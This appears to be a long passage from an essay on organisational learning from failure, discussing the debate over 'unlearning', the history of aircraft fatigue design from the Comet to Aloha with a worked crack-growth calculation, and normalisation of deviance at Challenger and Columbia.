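Howells and Scholderer (2016), in *Forget unlearning?*, argue that the field should drop the concept of unlearning, which they take to mean that managers can make later learning easier by first discarding knowledge. They reviewed the psychology again and, unlike Hedberg, found no basis for this idea. They then examined a selection of highly cited studies that claimed to have observed unlearning in organisations and concluded that none had. The studies typically described ordinary theory change, in which people meet what they take to be new facts and set aside an old understanding, without deleting it, in favour of a new one. Terms such as "learning", "discard of practice" and "extinction" (the fading of a response that is no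 longer rewarded) would cover every case they examined.

Research on memory supports them about deletion. In *Continuing Influences of To-Be-Forgotten Information*, Bjork and Bjork (1996) argue that new learning makes outdated information harder to retrieve but leaves it in memory at close to full strength, as recognition tests show. Psychologists once used the term "unlearning" for a mechanism in a theory of forgetting that Wixted (2004) describes as coherent but ultimately incorrect. However, the Bjorks also think people need some way to stop old information from interfering with new, which is close to Hedberg's original concern.

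Starbuck told Nguyen that he did not want to defend Hedberg's chapter and had disagreed with its focus on psychology, but that Howells and Scholderer make a serious mistake in not distinguishing people from organisations. A company can shred a manual or sell a machine, whereas a person can't delete a memory. This is a good answer to the objection that unlearning can't delete knowledge. It doesn't answer the objection that unlearning need not come before learning, because a company can shred the manual after everyone has learned the new method.

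In *How the concept of organizational unlearning contributes to studies of learning organizations*, Tsang (2017) objects that Howells and Scholderer miscited his work and that many of the faults they find in unlearning research are just as common in research on organisational learning. The second objection may be right, but it is a reason to doubt both literatures. His better argument is that joint ventures formed by acquiring an existing Chinese firm clearly showed unlearning. Yet in another paper that year, Tsang asked colleagues to stop "eulogizing" unlearning and complained that its supporters overpraise and overcomplicate the concept. Maccioni (2024) still finds no clear, consistent definition of it.

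Tsang's study of joint ventures suggests a way to test the disagreement. He compared *greenfield* ventures, which start from nothing, with *acquisition* ventures, which take over a state enterprise and its routines. If old routines get in the way, the same training should take longer to work in the acquired plants. But Howells and Scholderer could accept that result, since ordinary learning is also slower when people already know another way to do the work. The plants will also differ in other respects, such as the age of the workforce, which could explain the slower results.

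A sharper test would give similar acquired plants the same new procedure and vary only whether they removed the old one before the switch, at the switch or after the new one was working. If unlearning has to come first, the plants that removed the old procedure early should adopt the new one faster and slip back less. If ordinary learning explains the cases, early removal should bring no advantage, and might do harm by leaving plants without a procedure for a time. Klammer, Grisold and Nguyen (2019), in *Guest editorial*, report that most empirical studies instead relate unlearning to outcomes such as innovation, which can't show whether unlearning has to come first. A survey of 212 Chinese firms, *Organizational unlearning and knowledge transfer in cross-border M&A*, found that unlearning had no direct influence on how much knowledge moved between merged companies. It helped only indirectly,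 by making their routines and knowledge more compatible.

The Swedish case fits both accounts. Harkonen offered the right kind of explanation in 1987 and the navy rejected it, which looks like old beliefs blocking new ones. But his explanation was only a conjecture, and the navy changed its mind after it got recordings. The claim that organisations must discard old beliefs before they can adopt new ones is unproven until someone tests it better. An engineering team needs only the narrower point that manuals, tools and job descriptions preserve a practice until someone removes them, which is compatible with Howells and Scholderer's own term "discard of practice".

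### Labib's three loops

*Towards a Triple Loop Learning from Failures* (Labib, 2016) adds a third loop to Argyris and Schön's two and illustrates all three with the Fukushima disaster of 2011, in which a tsunami flooded a Japanese nuclear power station and its reactors melted down. In the first loop, engineers adjust the design to meet the same target, for example with waterproof door seals, mobile generators and battery packs. In the second, governments change the policy. Labib wants a regulator free of the industry's influence, and would give the International Atomic Energy Agency, now an advisory body, the power to license plants. In the third, governments change how they make decisions, and ask whether a disaster is possible rather than how probable it is. The Japanese regulator had told operators that they did not need to consider a total loss of power, partly because the probability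 was small.

Labib draws a related lesson from Bhopal, the Indian chemical plant where a leak of toxic gas killed several thousand people in 1984. The plant had a refrigerator to keep the chemical below 5 degrees Celsius, but someone turned it off to save about 20 dollars a day in electricity. He writes that third-loop learning means remembering that every decision rests on assumptions, and questioning those assumptions again whenever the situation changes.

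The third loop doesn't seem to be a new kind of learning. Replacing "improbable, so ignore it" with another rule changes an assumption behind the practice, which is already double-loop learning. The second loop is also open to doubt, because a new, independent regulator could keep using the old probabilities. "Possibility" needs a limit too, since almost anything is possible and no plant can be protected against everything. Labib sorts the lessons into loops after the event, and he quotes a review of the idea to acknowledge that it lacks empirical testing.

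His scheme is more useful as a reminder of where to look. An investigation that covers only the doors and batteries does not examine the regulator's reasoning, which applied to every plant in the country. He also quotes Shunsuke Kondo, a former chairman of Japan's Atomic Energy Commission, who thought the industry's quality campaigns had misled it. Emergency diesel generators rarely failed to start, and people took figures like that as proof that the plants were safe, the same mistake as at the invented power station but on a national scale.

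### Discarding the wrong thing

Turning off the refrigerator at Bhopal was also a way of giving up an established practice. It was deliberate and saved money, and whoever did it presumably thought the plant no longer needed the cooling. Hedberg's definition excludes such cases by requiring the discarded knowledge to be obsolete or misleading, but nobody can reliably judge that at the time. Starbuck grants that people often misjudge the value of what they have and predict the future badly. Other writers therefore define unlearning without judging what is discarded, which has the advantage that the term doesn't imply the change was an improvement.

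An organisation can also remove a safeguard without realising that it had one. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, airlines fitted cockpit doors that a pilot inside could keep locked even against a colleague who knew the code. The new doors kept hijackers out, but they also stopped the crew from reaching a pilot who meant harm, which the weaker doors had allowed. In November 2013, a pilot flying for LAM Mozambique Airlines locked out his co-pilot and deliberately crashed the plane, killing 33 people. Labib counts the crash as a warning that the industry ignored. In March 2015, a Germanwings co-pilot did the same and killed all 150 people on board.

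This makes some of Starbuck's advice risky for high-hazard work. He writes that there is normally no reason to trust that current methods were ever any good. That attitude suits an adhesive recipe, but many safety rules exist because somebody died. Before a team drops one, it should find out which hazard the rule guards against and whether that hazard has gone. At Bhopal the hazard remained because the gas was still in the tank. If the team can't find out, it could keep the old safeguard running until the new arrangement has its own record, although managers who object to spending 20 dollars a day may not agree to pay for both.

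## A worked case: how aircraft engineers replaced their fatigue rules

Metal can break under a load it has already carried thousands of times. Pressurising an airliner's cabin on every flight stretches the skin slightly, and after enough flights a crack may start at a rivet hole or a window corner and grow. Engineers call this *fatigue*. They have changed their basic approach to it three times since 1954, and the accident reports and regulations show fairly clearly which assumption each failure proved wrong.

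### Safe-life design and the Comet

In the early 1950s, designers followed an approach called *safe-life* design, in which they tried to make an airframe that would last its whole service life without significant cracks. They worked out how many flights a critical part could safely make, and the airline had to repair or replace the part when it reached that number. De Havilland, the British company that built the first jet airliner, the Comet, expected the cabin to last about 10,000 flights.

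The Comet cruised above 35,000 feet, twice as high as other airliners of the time, so its cabin had to hold in much more pressure. British rules required a cabin designed for twice its working pressure. De Havilland designed for two and a half times, and tested two sections of cabin to double pressure. According to the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955), both De Havilland and the Air Registration Board, which set the technical requirements, believed that a cabin that survived double pressure undamaged would not fail from fatigue in service.

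Engineers began to doubt this in 1952, after the Comet had entered service. Draft requirements for military transports called for 10,000 repeated loadings. In July 1953 de Havilland began repeatedly pressurising a nose section that it had already tested to double pressure. The skin cracked at a window corner after about 18,000 cycles. No Comet had then made more than about 800 pressurised flights, so the margin looked ample.

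On 10 January 1954, a Comet broke up near Elba after 1,290 pressurised flights, killing all 35 people on board. The airline suspended its Comet services, and a committee of engineers looked for possible causes. They thought fire was the most likely, and their only recommendation about fatigue concerned the wing. Flights resumed on 23 March after many modifications, which the Registration Board's chairman said would cover "every possibility that imagination has suggested". Sixteen days later, a Comet with 900 pressurised flights broke up near Naples, and another 21 people died.

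The government withdrew the Comet's certificate, and the Royal Aircraft Establishment, a government laboratory, put a whole Comet in a water tank and repeatedly raised and lowered the cabin pressure. It used water because a cabin filled with pressurised air would have exploded with the force of a 500-pound bomb when it burst, destroying the evidence. The aircraft had already made 1,230 pressurised flights, and its cabin split at the corner of a window after the equivalent of 1,830 more. Meanwhile, the navy was searching the seabed off Elba with underwater television, and an Italian fishing boat brought up the piece of cabin roof where the first break had occurred. It had signs of fatigue at a bolt hole next to an aerial window.

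One cabin lasted 18,000 cycles and the other about 3,060, at least partly because the first had been through the double-pressure test. That test had permanently stretched the metal at the window corners, where the stress was highest, which reduced the stress there in every later cycle and made the specimen more resistant to fatigue than any Comet in service. De Havilland's chief structural engineer told the inquiry that he had known this might happen but had thought the margin large enough to cover it. The court found that reasonable given what was known at the time, but his reasoning was flawed because the margin came from the same fatigue test that he had reason to doubt.

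Even a fair test of one cabin would have been weak evidence of how long other Comets would last. The court noted that, at high stresses, the number of cycles that nominally identical structures survive can vary by a factor of at least nine. If the test cabin had been one of the strongest, it could have lasted 18,000 cycles while other Comets failed at 2,000.

According to the US Federal Aviation Administration's web page *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*, a British requirement of July 1956 ordered fatigue tests on a complete cabin that had not already been used for strength tests. This corrected the test, but safety still depended on a crack-free "safe life". The bigger change came in the late 1950s, when engineers stopped relying on safe lives alone. Wanhill, Molent and Barter (2016) explain in *Milestone Case Histories in Aircraft Structural Integrity* that cracks could appear much earlier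 than the analysis predicted, and that an airline relying only on safe lives would have had to scrap major components uneconomically early.

### Fail-safe design and its limits

In *fail-safe* design, engineers still aim for a long life without significant cracks, but they accept that a part may crack or break in service. The rest of the structure must then carry the load until somebody notices the damage, so they give the load more than one path and make the structure easy to inspect. For example, a later analysis of the Comet's cabin, cited by Wanhill and colleagues, found that the skin could have tolerated long, easily visible cracks midway between the openings cut in the frames, but not along the line of the openings, where it would have needed extra straps to stop them.

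The US Air Force learned from its own accidents. It had accepted the B-47 bomber in 1950 after a static test, which applies a heavy load but does not repeat it thousands of times. In March and April 1958, four B-47s failed from fatigue within a month, two of them after fewer than 1,300 flight hours. Mechanics enlarged and inspected bolt holes and fitted bigger bolts and pins across a fleet of more than 1,600 aircraft. The Air Force also began a permanent structural integrity programme with full-scale fatigue tests. However, it kept using safe-life predictions while civil designers were moving to fail-safe structures.

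Those predictions assumed that a new part which had passed inspection had no cracks. On 22 December 1969, an F-111 fighter-bomber lost its left wing and both crew members died. Joyful Public Speaking (2012), a blog whose writer heard about the case in a university lecture two years after the crash, reports that inspectors had missed a crack in the forged hinge on which the wing swung. According to World War Wings' *The F-111’s Fatal Flaw*, the crack was only millimetres deep and grew to a critical size in roughly a hundred hours of flying. The crash also exposed a limit of fail-safe design, because nothing else could hold the wing on when the hinge broke.

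A second load path may not be enough either. John W. Lincoln, writing on US Air Force structures, says the loss of an F-4 fighter in January 1973 proved that a structure is fail-safe only if inspectors find the broken member before the backup fails.

Civil aviation had the same problem on 14 May 1977, when a Boeing 707 freighter approaching Lusaka, Zambia, lost the right half of its horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. The aircraft dived into the ground from about 800 feet, killing all six people on board. It was 14 years old and had made 16,723 flights, according to the Aviation Safety Network. The British inspector's report, *Aircraft Accident Report No. 9/78* (Wilkinson, 1979), attributed the loss to "a combination of metal fatigue and inadequate failsafe design", as quoted by the Aviation Safety Network.

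The fatigue had started in the top chord, the upper edge of the stabiliser's rear beam. The Accidents Investigation Branch's *AIB Accident Findings* (2022), an online copy of the report's conclusions, adds that neither the airline's inspections nor those Boeing recommended could reliably detect a partial crack there, though they would probably have caught a chord that had broken completely. Safety therefore depended on the tail surviving with a broken chord until the next inspection, but on this aircraft it failed before then.

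Nobody had fatigue-tested this stabiliser before American or British officials certified it. As the FAA's *Boeing 707-300* explains, Boeing had shown that the stabiliser on earlier 707s was fail-safe, but the later model had a different one. Regulators at first didn't require full-scale tests of fail-safe designs. When they began to, they exempted some designs that used the methods of an aircraft already tested, on the assumption that a changed design could rely on its predecessor's evidence. Wanhill and colleagues call this "grandfathering", and regulators no longer allow it.

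### Damage tolerance: assume the crack is there

The US Air Force adopted a third approach, *damage tolerance*, after the F-111 crash, and the FAA brought it into civil rules in 1978. The FAA's *AC 25.571-1* (1978), guidance on the revised rule, required it wherever designers could make it work. Engineers assume that a crack exists, calculate how fast it will grow, and schedule inspections to find it before it becomes critical, meaning too long for the part to carry its required loads. The current rule, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Damage—tolerance and fatigue evaluation of structure*, covers manufacturing defects, corrosion and accidental damage as well as fatigue.

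The simplest way to calculate the growth is the Paris law, after the American engineer Paul Paris:

da/dN = C(ΔK)^m, with ΔK = YΔσ√(πa)

- a is the length of the crack in metres, or half the length if it grows at both ends.
- N is the number of load cycles. Here one flight is one cycle, so da/dN is the growth per flight.
- Δσ is the range of stress in each cycle, in megapascals (MPa).
- Y is a number without units that depends on the shape of the crack and the part.
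- ΔK, the range of stress intensity, combines the stress and the crack length into a measure of how severely each cycle loads the crack's tip. Its unit is MPa√m.
- C and m are constants that engineers measure for each material.

In an illustrative case, C = 1 × 10⁻¹⁰ (in metres and MPa√m), m = 3, Y = 1, Δσ = 100 MPa, and the crack becomes critical at 25 mm. When the crack is 2 mm long, ΔK is about 7.9 and the crack grows by 0.00005 mm per flight. At 25 mm, ΔK is about 28 and it grows 44 times faster.

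Because the growth rate keeps changing, the number of flights comes from integrating dN = da/[C(ΔK)^m] from the starting length a₀ to the critical length a_c. For m = 3 this gives

N = 2/[C(YΔσ√π)³] × (1/√a₀ − 1/√a_c)

With these values, the first factor is about 3,592. If inspectors can find a 2 mm crack, the term in brackets is 22.36 − 6.32, and the crack takes about 57,600 flights to become critical. If they can't find the crack until it reaches 10 mm, the term is 10 − 6.32, and they have about 13,200 flights before it becomes critical.

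Engineers then divide by a safety factor, here two, so that a crack which becomes detectable just after one inspection can be found at either of the next two. For the same part, metal and load, the 2 mm method allows 28,800 flights between inspections and the 10 mm method 6,600. An airline that replaced a sensitive electronic probe with a quick visual check, but still inspected every 28,800 flights, could miss a crack altogether, because the crack could grow from visible to critical in less than half that interval.

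The inspection method is therefore part of the design. A designer who expects airlines to use the cheaper method can schedule more inspections, or lower the stress by using thicker metal, which adds weight. Raising the critical length helps much less, because a crack is short for most of its life. If the part could survive a 50 mm crack, the 2 mm method would allow only about 12 per cent more flights.

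The calculated life also depends on how pilots fly the aircraft. If they flew harder and raised the stress range by 20 per cent, the 57,600 flights would fall to about 33,300, because with m = 3 the crack growth rate rises with the cube of the stress range. Lincoln describes a failure of this kind in the T-38, a US Air Force trainer. The training command changed how it used the aircraft without telling the maintenance engineers, who left the inspection intervals unchanged.

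Real loads are also less regular than in the example, and an occasional heavy load can slow a crack's growth. In a 1962 test of a US military aircraft, engineers applied unusually high loads every 200 simulated flights to leave readable marks on the crack surfaces. The National Academies' *Aging of U.S. Air Force Aircraft* (1997) reports that these loads artificially prolonged the test, and that more cracks appeared in the wing when engineers repeated the test without them in 1972. The overloads acted differently from those on the Comet, but eight years after the Comet inquiry, testers' overloads had again made an aircraft seem more durable than it was.

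### Aloha and the crack that was not alone

The example has one crack in otherwise sound metal. On 28 April 1988, an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 was flying at 24,000 feet between two Hawaiian islands when about 18 feet of the cabin's upper skin tore away. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aircraft Accident Report* (1989) records that the decompression swept a flight attendant overboard and seriously injured eight other people. The pilots landed on Maui. The aircraft had made 89,680 flights, according to *89,680 Cycles*, an account on the aviation website Aero Corner.

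The 737 was designed before the 1978 rule, but its structure should still have kept a tear to less than two frame spacings, about 40 inches. *Demonstrating damage tolerance of composite airframes*, a NASA conference abstract, explains that many small cracks had probably started at neighbouring fastener holes along one joint and then linked up. Designers had not allowed for this, and their barriers to a single long crack depended on sound metal ahead of it.

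Suppose that neighbouring cracks join up when each is 5 mm long. With the illustrative numbers, a 2 mm crack reaches that length in about 29,500 flights, so inspectors checking every 28,800 flights would have one chance to find it instead of two. Inspectors who could only see cracks of at least 10 mm would have none. Even this is optimistic, because the formula treats each crack as if it were alone, and neighbouring cracks raise the stress on each other.

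People had also missed several chances to catch the damage. Boeing had found early on that the bonding in this type of joint was unreliable, and later proposed that airlines inspect all such joints. NTSB (1989) criticised the FAA for not making all of those inspections compulsory, and Aloha's managers for supervising maintenance badly. According to the FAA's *Boeing 737-200*, one passenger saw a crack in the fuselage as she boarded but didn't tell the crew before take-off.

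In March 1998, the FAA's *Fatigue Evaluation of Structure* (1998) began to require evidence about widespread cracking from full-scale fatigue tests. A stricter rule followed in November 2010. Manufacturers of new airliners must now set a *limit of validity*, the age up to which their engineering data support the maintenance programme. AIN's *FAA Issues Final Transport Category Fatigue Rule* (2010) reports that an aircraft that reaches the limit can't fly unless somebody gets approval for an extension. The Flight Safety Foundation (2011) quotes the FAA as saying that widespread damage is "certain if the airplane is operated long enough".

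### How deep the revisions went, and how long they took

| Assumption | Failure that broke it | What replaced it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cabin that survives double pressure is safe from fatigue | Comet, 1954 | Fatigue tests on an unused cabin | About two and a half years |
| An airframe can stay free of significant cracks for its whole life | Comet, 1954 | Fail-safe design | Roughly three to five years |
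| A new part has no cracks | F-111, 1969 | Damage tolerance | Almost nine years to reach civil rules |
| Inspectors will find a broken part before its backup fails | Lusaka, 1977 | Inspection intervals based on crack growth | Sixteen months, but the concern was older |
| A crack grows alone in sound metal | Aloha, 1988 | Evidence from full-scale tests, then a limit of validity | Ten years, then twelve more |

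The modifications after Elba were single-loop learning. The engineers changed a great deal, but nobody on the committee stopped believing that the cabin test was sound. Fitting bigger bolts to the B-47 was also single-loop learning. Most of the 100 or so orders that the FAA issued about widespread cracking before 2010 were too, since an order to inspect or repair one type of aircraft does not change the general rule.

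The 1956 test rule is harder to classify. It changed an assumption about testing, so it was double-loop with respect to that assumption, but engineers still believed that safety could rest on a crack-free airframe. Fail-safe design, damage tolerance and the limit of validity were all double-loop changes. With fail-safe design, engineers stopped relying on a crack-free airframe for safety, though they still aimed for a long life without significant cracks. With damage tolerance, they stopped assuming that a new part is sound. With the limit of validity, they gave up the hope that good inspections could keep an aircraft flying indefinitely.

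This table simplifies the history. The chief inspector sent Wilkinson's report on the Lusaka crash to the minister on 8 February 1979, more than four months after the FAA issued its guidance on the 1978 rule, yet the crash is often listed as a cause of that rule. The FAA's *Fuselage Structural Integrity Forum* (2011) says more cautiously that the crash, along with the loss of another "fail-safe" airliner in 1976, reinforced existing concerns.

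Engineers also kept some of the old rules. They still design most landing gear for a safe life, because it can't easily have a backup, and the US Air Force again asks its designers to consider redundant load paths where practicable. The limit of validity revives part of safe-life design by setting an age at which an aircraft must stop flying. Engineers gave up the assumption that any one of these methods was enough, but their history gives little support to the idea that people must discard old knowledge before they can learn.

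Physical evidence made the deeper changes possible. Before the navy recovered the cabin, a capable committee could still believe that a fire was to blame. The Naples aircraft sank in much deeper water, and the court could say only that its loss was probably due to the same cause. Wreckage alone might not have settled the matter, because the Registration Board's chief technical officer still doubted at the inquiry that fatigue was the cause. The tank test showed that a Comet cabin could fail after about 3,000 flights, regardless of earlier calculations. De Havilland then repaired the cabin, and the laboratory measured the stress at the windows. *Behaviour of Skin Fatigue Cracks at the Corners of Windows* (Atkinson, Winkworth and Norris, 1962) reports that British researchers were still testing old Comet fuselages in 1960.

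A regulator could then apply the lesson to every manufacturer, including those that had not had the accident. A common rule removes much of the disadvantage a company faces when it pays for heavier structures or extra tests and its competitors don't have to. Aviation's incident reporting systems also spread lessons, though the Boeing 737 MAX crashes show that certification can still go badly wrong. But a regulator can also require less than the evidence supports. Before Aloha, the FAA required fewer inspections than Boeing had proposed. In 2010, it dropped a proposal to make companies check most repairs and alterations for widespread cracking, although its 2007 rule, *Damage Tolerance Data for Repairs and Alterations*, already required manufacturers to give airlines damage-tolerance data for them.

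## Why warnings and near misses often change nothing

Aircraft engineers mostly changed their fatigue rules after an airliner had broken up, although some of the evidence had come earlier. A Comet nose section cracked at a window corner in a test before the crash near Elba, and a passenger noticed a crack in the Aloha 737 as she boarded. Barry Turner, a British sociologist, thought warnings like these came before most disasters. In *Man-Made Disasters* (1978) he tried to explain why people don't act on what they have seen.

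### Turner's incubation period

Turner worked from official inquiries into British accidents over eleven years. *Barry Turner*, a journal article about him, describes the stages he identified in how accidents develop. An organisation starts with accepted beliefs about its hazards and with precautions that match them. During the *incubation period* that follows, events that contradict those beliefs accumulate, but people overlook them or explain them away. This period ends with a precipitating event, such as an explosion, after which everyone can see how the earlier events were connected.

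One of Turner's cases was Aberfan, the Welsh village where a tip of colliery waste slid onto a school in 1966 and killed 144 people. Tips there had slid before, and residents had complained. Turner noticed that officials readily dismissed complaints from outsiders because they assumed outsiders knew less than they did. Choo (2008), in *Organizational Disasters*, likewise argues that errors and warnings usually build up for a long time before the final mistake that people tend to blame.

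Turner started from disasters, just as the researchers who studied unlearning started from failing companies. Nobody holds an inquiry into ignored complaints at organisations that never had a disaster, so a manager can't use his stages to judge how worrying a particular oddity is. The loss of the space shuttle Challenger can be examined more closely because NASA recorded what it decided after each flight.

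### How NASA came to accept damaged O-rings

Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its two solid rocket boosters. Each booster was a stack of steel cases, and every joint between them had two rubber O-rings, the second as a backup. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, the contractor, had expected hot gas to touch the rings.

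The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who spent years studying this case, coined the term *normalisation of deviance* for the way people gradually accept a known departure from the design because no disaster has followed. Engineers analyse an anomaly, managers accept it as a known risk, and the accepted damage becomes the baseline against which they judge the next anomaly.

The anomaly first appeared on the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, when hot gas eroded a primary O-ring to a depth of 0.053 inches. In a 1977 test, the joint it sealed had opened under pressure, although Thiokol had calculated that it would close, and engineers at NASA's Marshall centre had called the design unacceptable.

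Thiokol traced the damage to small holes in the putty that shielded the rings. The holes focused the gas into a jet, which Thiokol calculated could remove at most 0.090 inches of rubber. In the laboratory, a ring with 0.095 inches missing still held pressure. If the calculation was right, this left a margin of 0.005 inches.

Gas eroded two more rings on a flight in February 1984, but according to the problem report, no remedial action was required. At the top-level review before the next launch, managers approved the flight while "accepting the possibility of some O-ring erosion". The baseline had moved from no contact with hot gas to erosion of up to 0.090 inches, without any redesign.

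In January 1985 a shuttle flew with its booster joints at 53 degrees Fahrenheit, the coldest of any flight until then. Soot got past a primary O-ring, and for the first time heat reached a backup ring. Thiokol concluded that the condition was "not desirable but is acceptable". Top-level reviewers were told that the backup ring made it acceptable, although NASA had officially stopped relying on that ring in December 1982, after tests showed it could lose contact as the pressure rose.

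The next surprise, on a flight in April 1985, should have been harder to dismiss. A primary ring in a nozzle joint never sealed, and gas eroded it by 0.171 inches, nearly twice the supposed maximum, and damaged the ring behind it. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, imposed a *launch constraint*, a formal block on flying until someone had resolved the problem or shown that it wouldn't recur. He then waived it for every later flight.

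Mulloy concluded that the leak test before that flight, at 100 pounds per square inch, had been too weak, so the putty had hidden a ring that couldn't seal. Technicians would now test every nozzle joint at 200 pounds. His explanation was reasonable, but NASA and Thiokol both knew that the test itself blew holes in the putty. The share of flights with trouble in the nozzle joints rose from 12 per cent with the original 50-pound test to 56 per cent at 100 pounds and 88 per cent at 200.

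Thiokol had also tested how well the rubber sprang back when the metal moved away from it. At 100 degrees the rubber kept contact, at 75 it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50 it had not regained contact when the engineers stopped the test after ten minutes. The joints were at 31 degrees when Challenger launched. According to *Power to Explore*, NASA's history of the Marshall centre, Thiokol's engineers had warned about the cold the night before, but their own executives and Marshall's managers rejected a delay.

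### Did anyone know they were gambling?

Members of the Presidential Commission put much of the blame on managers who had not told their superiors how bad the problem was. Vaughan disagrees. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* quotes her conclusion that nobody was playing Russian roulette, because the engineering analysis and the safe returns had convinced people that flying was safe. In *System Effects*, she explains that an incident was often followed by a flight with little or no damage, which suggested that the last fix had worked. Some incidents, like the one in cold weather, had causes that seemed unlikely to recur. The rest became so frequent that they looked like normal operation.

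Vaughan also writes that everyone at the agency knew about the O-ring problem and its history, and differed only in how they defined the risk. That is hard to reconcile with what officials told the Commission. NASA's chief engineer said that he would have insisted on a design change if he had known in 1982 that the joint had no reliable backup, and the head of the astronaut office called it "the secret seal". Witnesses have reasons to claim ignorance after a disaster, but both accounts can be mostly right, because officials at headquarters knew that the rings eroded without knowing how unreliable the backup was. Vaughan's own idea of *structural secrecy* accounts for this gap. Senior reviewers depended on the project's engineers for their information, so reviewers at each level tended to approve the judgement of the level below.

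### The same steps with foam

NASA redesigned the joint but lost a second shuttle, Columbia, 17 years later. On 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam came off Columbia's external fuel tank and struck the left wing. The shuttle broke up during re-entry on 1 February, killing all seven people on board.

NASA originally required that the tank shed no debris that could endanger the crew. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) traces how NASA stopped enforcing that requirement. Debris hit Columbia on the first shuttle flight, in 1981, and technicians had to replace more than 300 heat-shield tiles. In 1983 a 19-by-12-inch piece came off the left *bipod ramp*, a foam wedge over a fitting that joined the tank to the shuttle. NASA had a sound rule that engineers must resolve such an anomaly, or prove it harmless, before the next launch. But managers closed the case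 because technicians had repaired the tiles, and the paperwork did not address why the foam had come off.

In 1992 a piece of foam caused the worst area of tile damage in shuttle history up to that time. One NASA office called the foam loss an "accepted flight risk", while another decided it was not a safety issue. Over the years people used these contradictory labels almost interchangeably. By 1993 managers were closing foam cases as "in-family", meaning within past experience. NASA had introduced that term after Challenger so that unfamiliar problems would get more attention, but as a result familiar ones got less.

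In October 2002, two flights before Columbia's last, a piece of the ramp gouged the foam on a booster. NASA's photographic analysts asked managers to class it as an anomaly, which would have required an answer before the next launch. Managers instead assigned an "action" due after that launch, and later let the deadline slip past Columbia's flight too. They were under pressure to launch a section of the space station by 19 February 2004, and headquarters sent them a screensaver counting down to that date.

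At the review before the next flight, one briefing slide stated that the probability of losing ramp foam was no higher or lower than on earlier flights. That was true, but the Board put the rate at about one flight in ten, based on seven losses in the 72 flights with usable pictures. NASA's safety office put the chance of no loss at 99 per cent. It had counted only the 61 flights since the last loss it knew of, and had included both the left and right ramps, although foam had never come off the right one. The 99 per cent figure probably came from one loss among those 122 ramps, a rate of 0.8 per cent.

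Before the Challenger accident, Thiokol's engineers had written increasingly worried memos about O-rings. But the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found no similar trail of memos about foam, and by 2003 hardly anyone was arguing about foam. When engineers did become concerned, after the strike on Columbia, managers declined to ask for pictures of the wing while the shuttle was in orbit.

### What 24 safe flights prove

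Challenger was the 25th shuttle to launch. If the true chance of losing a shuttle had been 1 in 25 on every flight, the chance of 24 safe returns in a row would have been

(24/25)^24 ≈ 0.38

So the shuttle's perfect record proved little, like the Falcon 9's run of successes before CRS-7. (The calculation assumes the same risk on every flight, which wasn't true of the shuttle.)

The physicist Richard Feynman, who sat on the Presidential Commission, found that NASA's estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on any one flight ranged from about 1 in 100, from working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, from management. If the engineers were right, a shuttle would still complete 24 flights safely 79 per cent of the time. If the managers were right, it would almost always do so. The 24 safe flights were therefore weak evidence for the managers' figure, and someone who had initially thought the two figures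 equally likely should afterwards have given it a probability of only about 56 per cent.

The space shuttle flew 24 times before the Challenger accident, and NASA recovered the boosters from 23 of those flights. According to the Presidential Commission's record of each flight, O-rings came back eroded or heated from 14 of the 23. Feynman objected that managers took the survival of these flights as evidence of safety, when the erosion was a warning that the equipment was not working as designed.

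William Starbuck and Frances Milliken described another effect of success in *Challenger: Fine-Tuning the Odds Until Something Breaks* (1988). Engineers include safety margins because they don't know exactly what a system will meet. When the system keeps working, managers start to see the margins as waste and trim them to save money or time. Each cut is a small experiment, and each success seems to justify another cut. Some trimming is reasonable, because some margins really are wasteful and an organisation that never trimmed any would become too expensive to stay in business. But success doesn't show how much margin remains, so people who rely on it alone discover the limit only when the system fails.

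### How people judge a lucky escape

In one of the experiments mentioned earlier, from *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley of Georgetown University asked participants to rate a project manager who had launched an unmanned spacecraft after cutting corners, such as skipping a review. In one version, the mission simply succeeded. In another, a design flaw caused a problem in flight, but the sun's position happened to save the mission. In a third, the sun's position was unlucky and the spacecraft was lost. The manager had made the same decisions in every version, but participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one and the unlucky manager lower than both.

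In a second experiment, participants controlled a rover on Mars and had to decide whether to drive on when a severe sandstorm was almost certain. They knew that a severe storm had a 40 per cent chance of wrecking the wheels. All participants saw the same failure data, but one group also read a paragraph about earlier near misses. *How to Avoid Catastrophe* (2011), by Tinsley, Dillon and Peter Madsen, reports that about 75 per cent of the near-miss group drove on, compared with 13 per cent of the others.

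Some of this could be sensible, since a rover that keeps surviving storms gives a driver reason to doubt the 40 per cent figure. But both groups still put the risk at 40 per cent, and those who knew of the near misses were more comfortable with it. If engineers react the same way, repeating the official risk figure to a team that has had near misses may not make it more careful. The participants risked only an imaginary rover, though, so the gap between the groups may be a different size among engineers.

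Later work found that some near misses make people more careful. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, studied this using hurricanes and an oil rig in the path of a storm. Participants took more risk after an event they saw as a disaster that did not happen, but more precautions after one they saw as a disaster that almost happened, for instance because a tree had crushed a neighbour's empty car. Both kinds of near miss can be equally informative about the hazard. AIHA's *Interpreting Near Misses*, an article for occupational hygienists, adds that most people find near misses reassuring, and that safety professionals are nearly alone in routinely treating them as warnings.

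### Airlines that learned, and from what

Airlines employ people to think that way. Risk and Regulation's *The invisible work of risk management* describes flight safety investigators who spend much of their time reading front-line staff's brief reports of minor incidents and little of it among wreckage. Airlines should therefore be at least as likely as any other industry to learn from near misses.

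Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016), in *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses*, examined whether US airlines' accident records improved after different kinds of event between 1990 and 2007. They compared each airline with itself over time. Airlines improved after accidents, both their own and other companies', and after near misses in which the danger was obvious. They didn't improve after near misses with no clear sign of serious danger.

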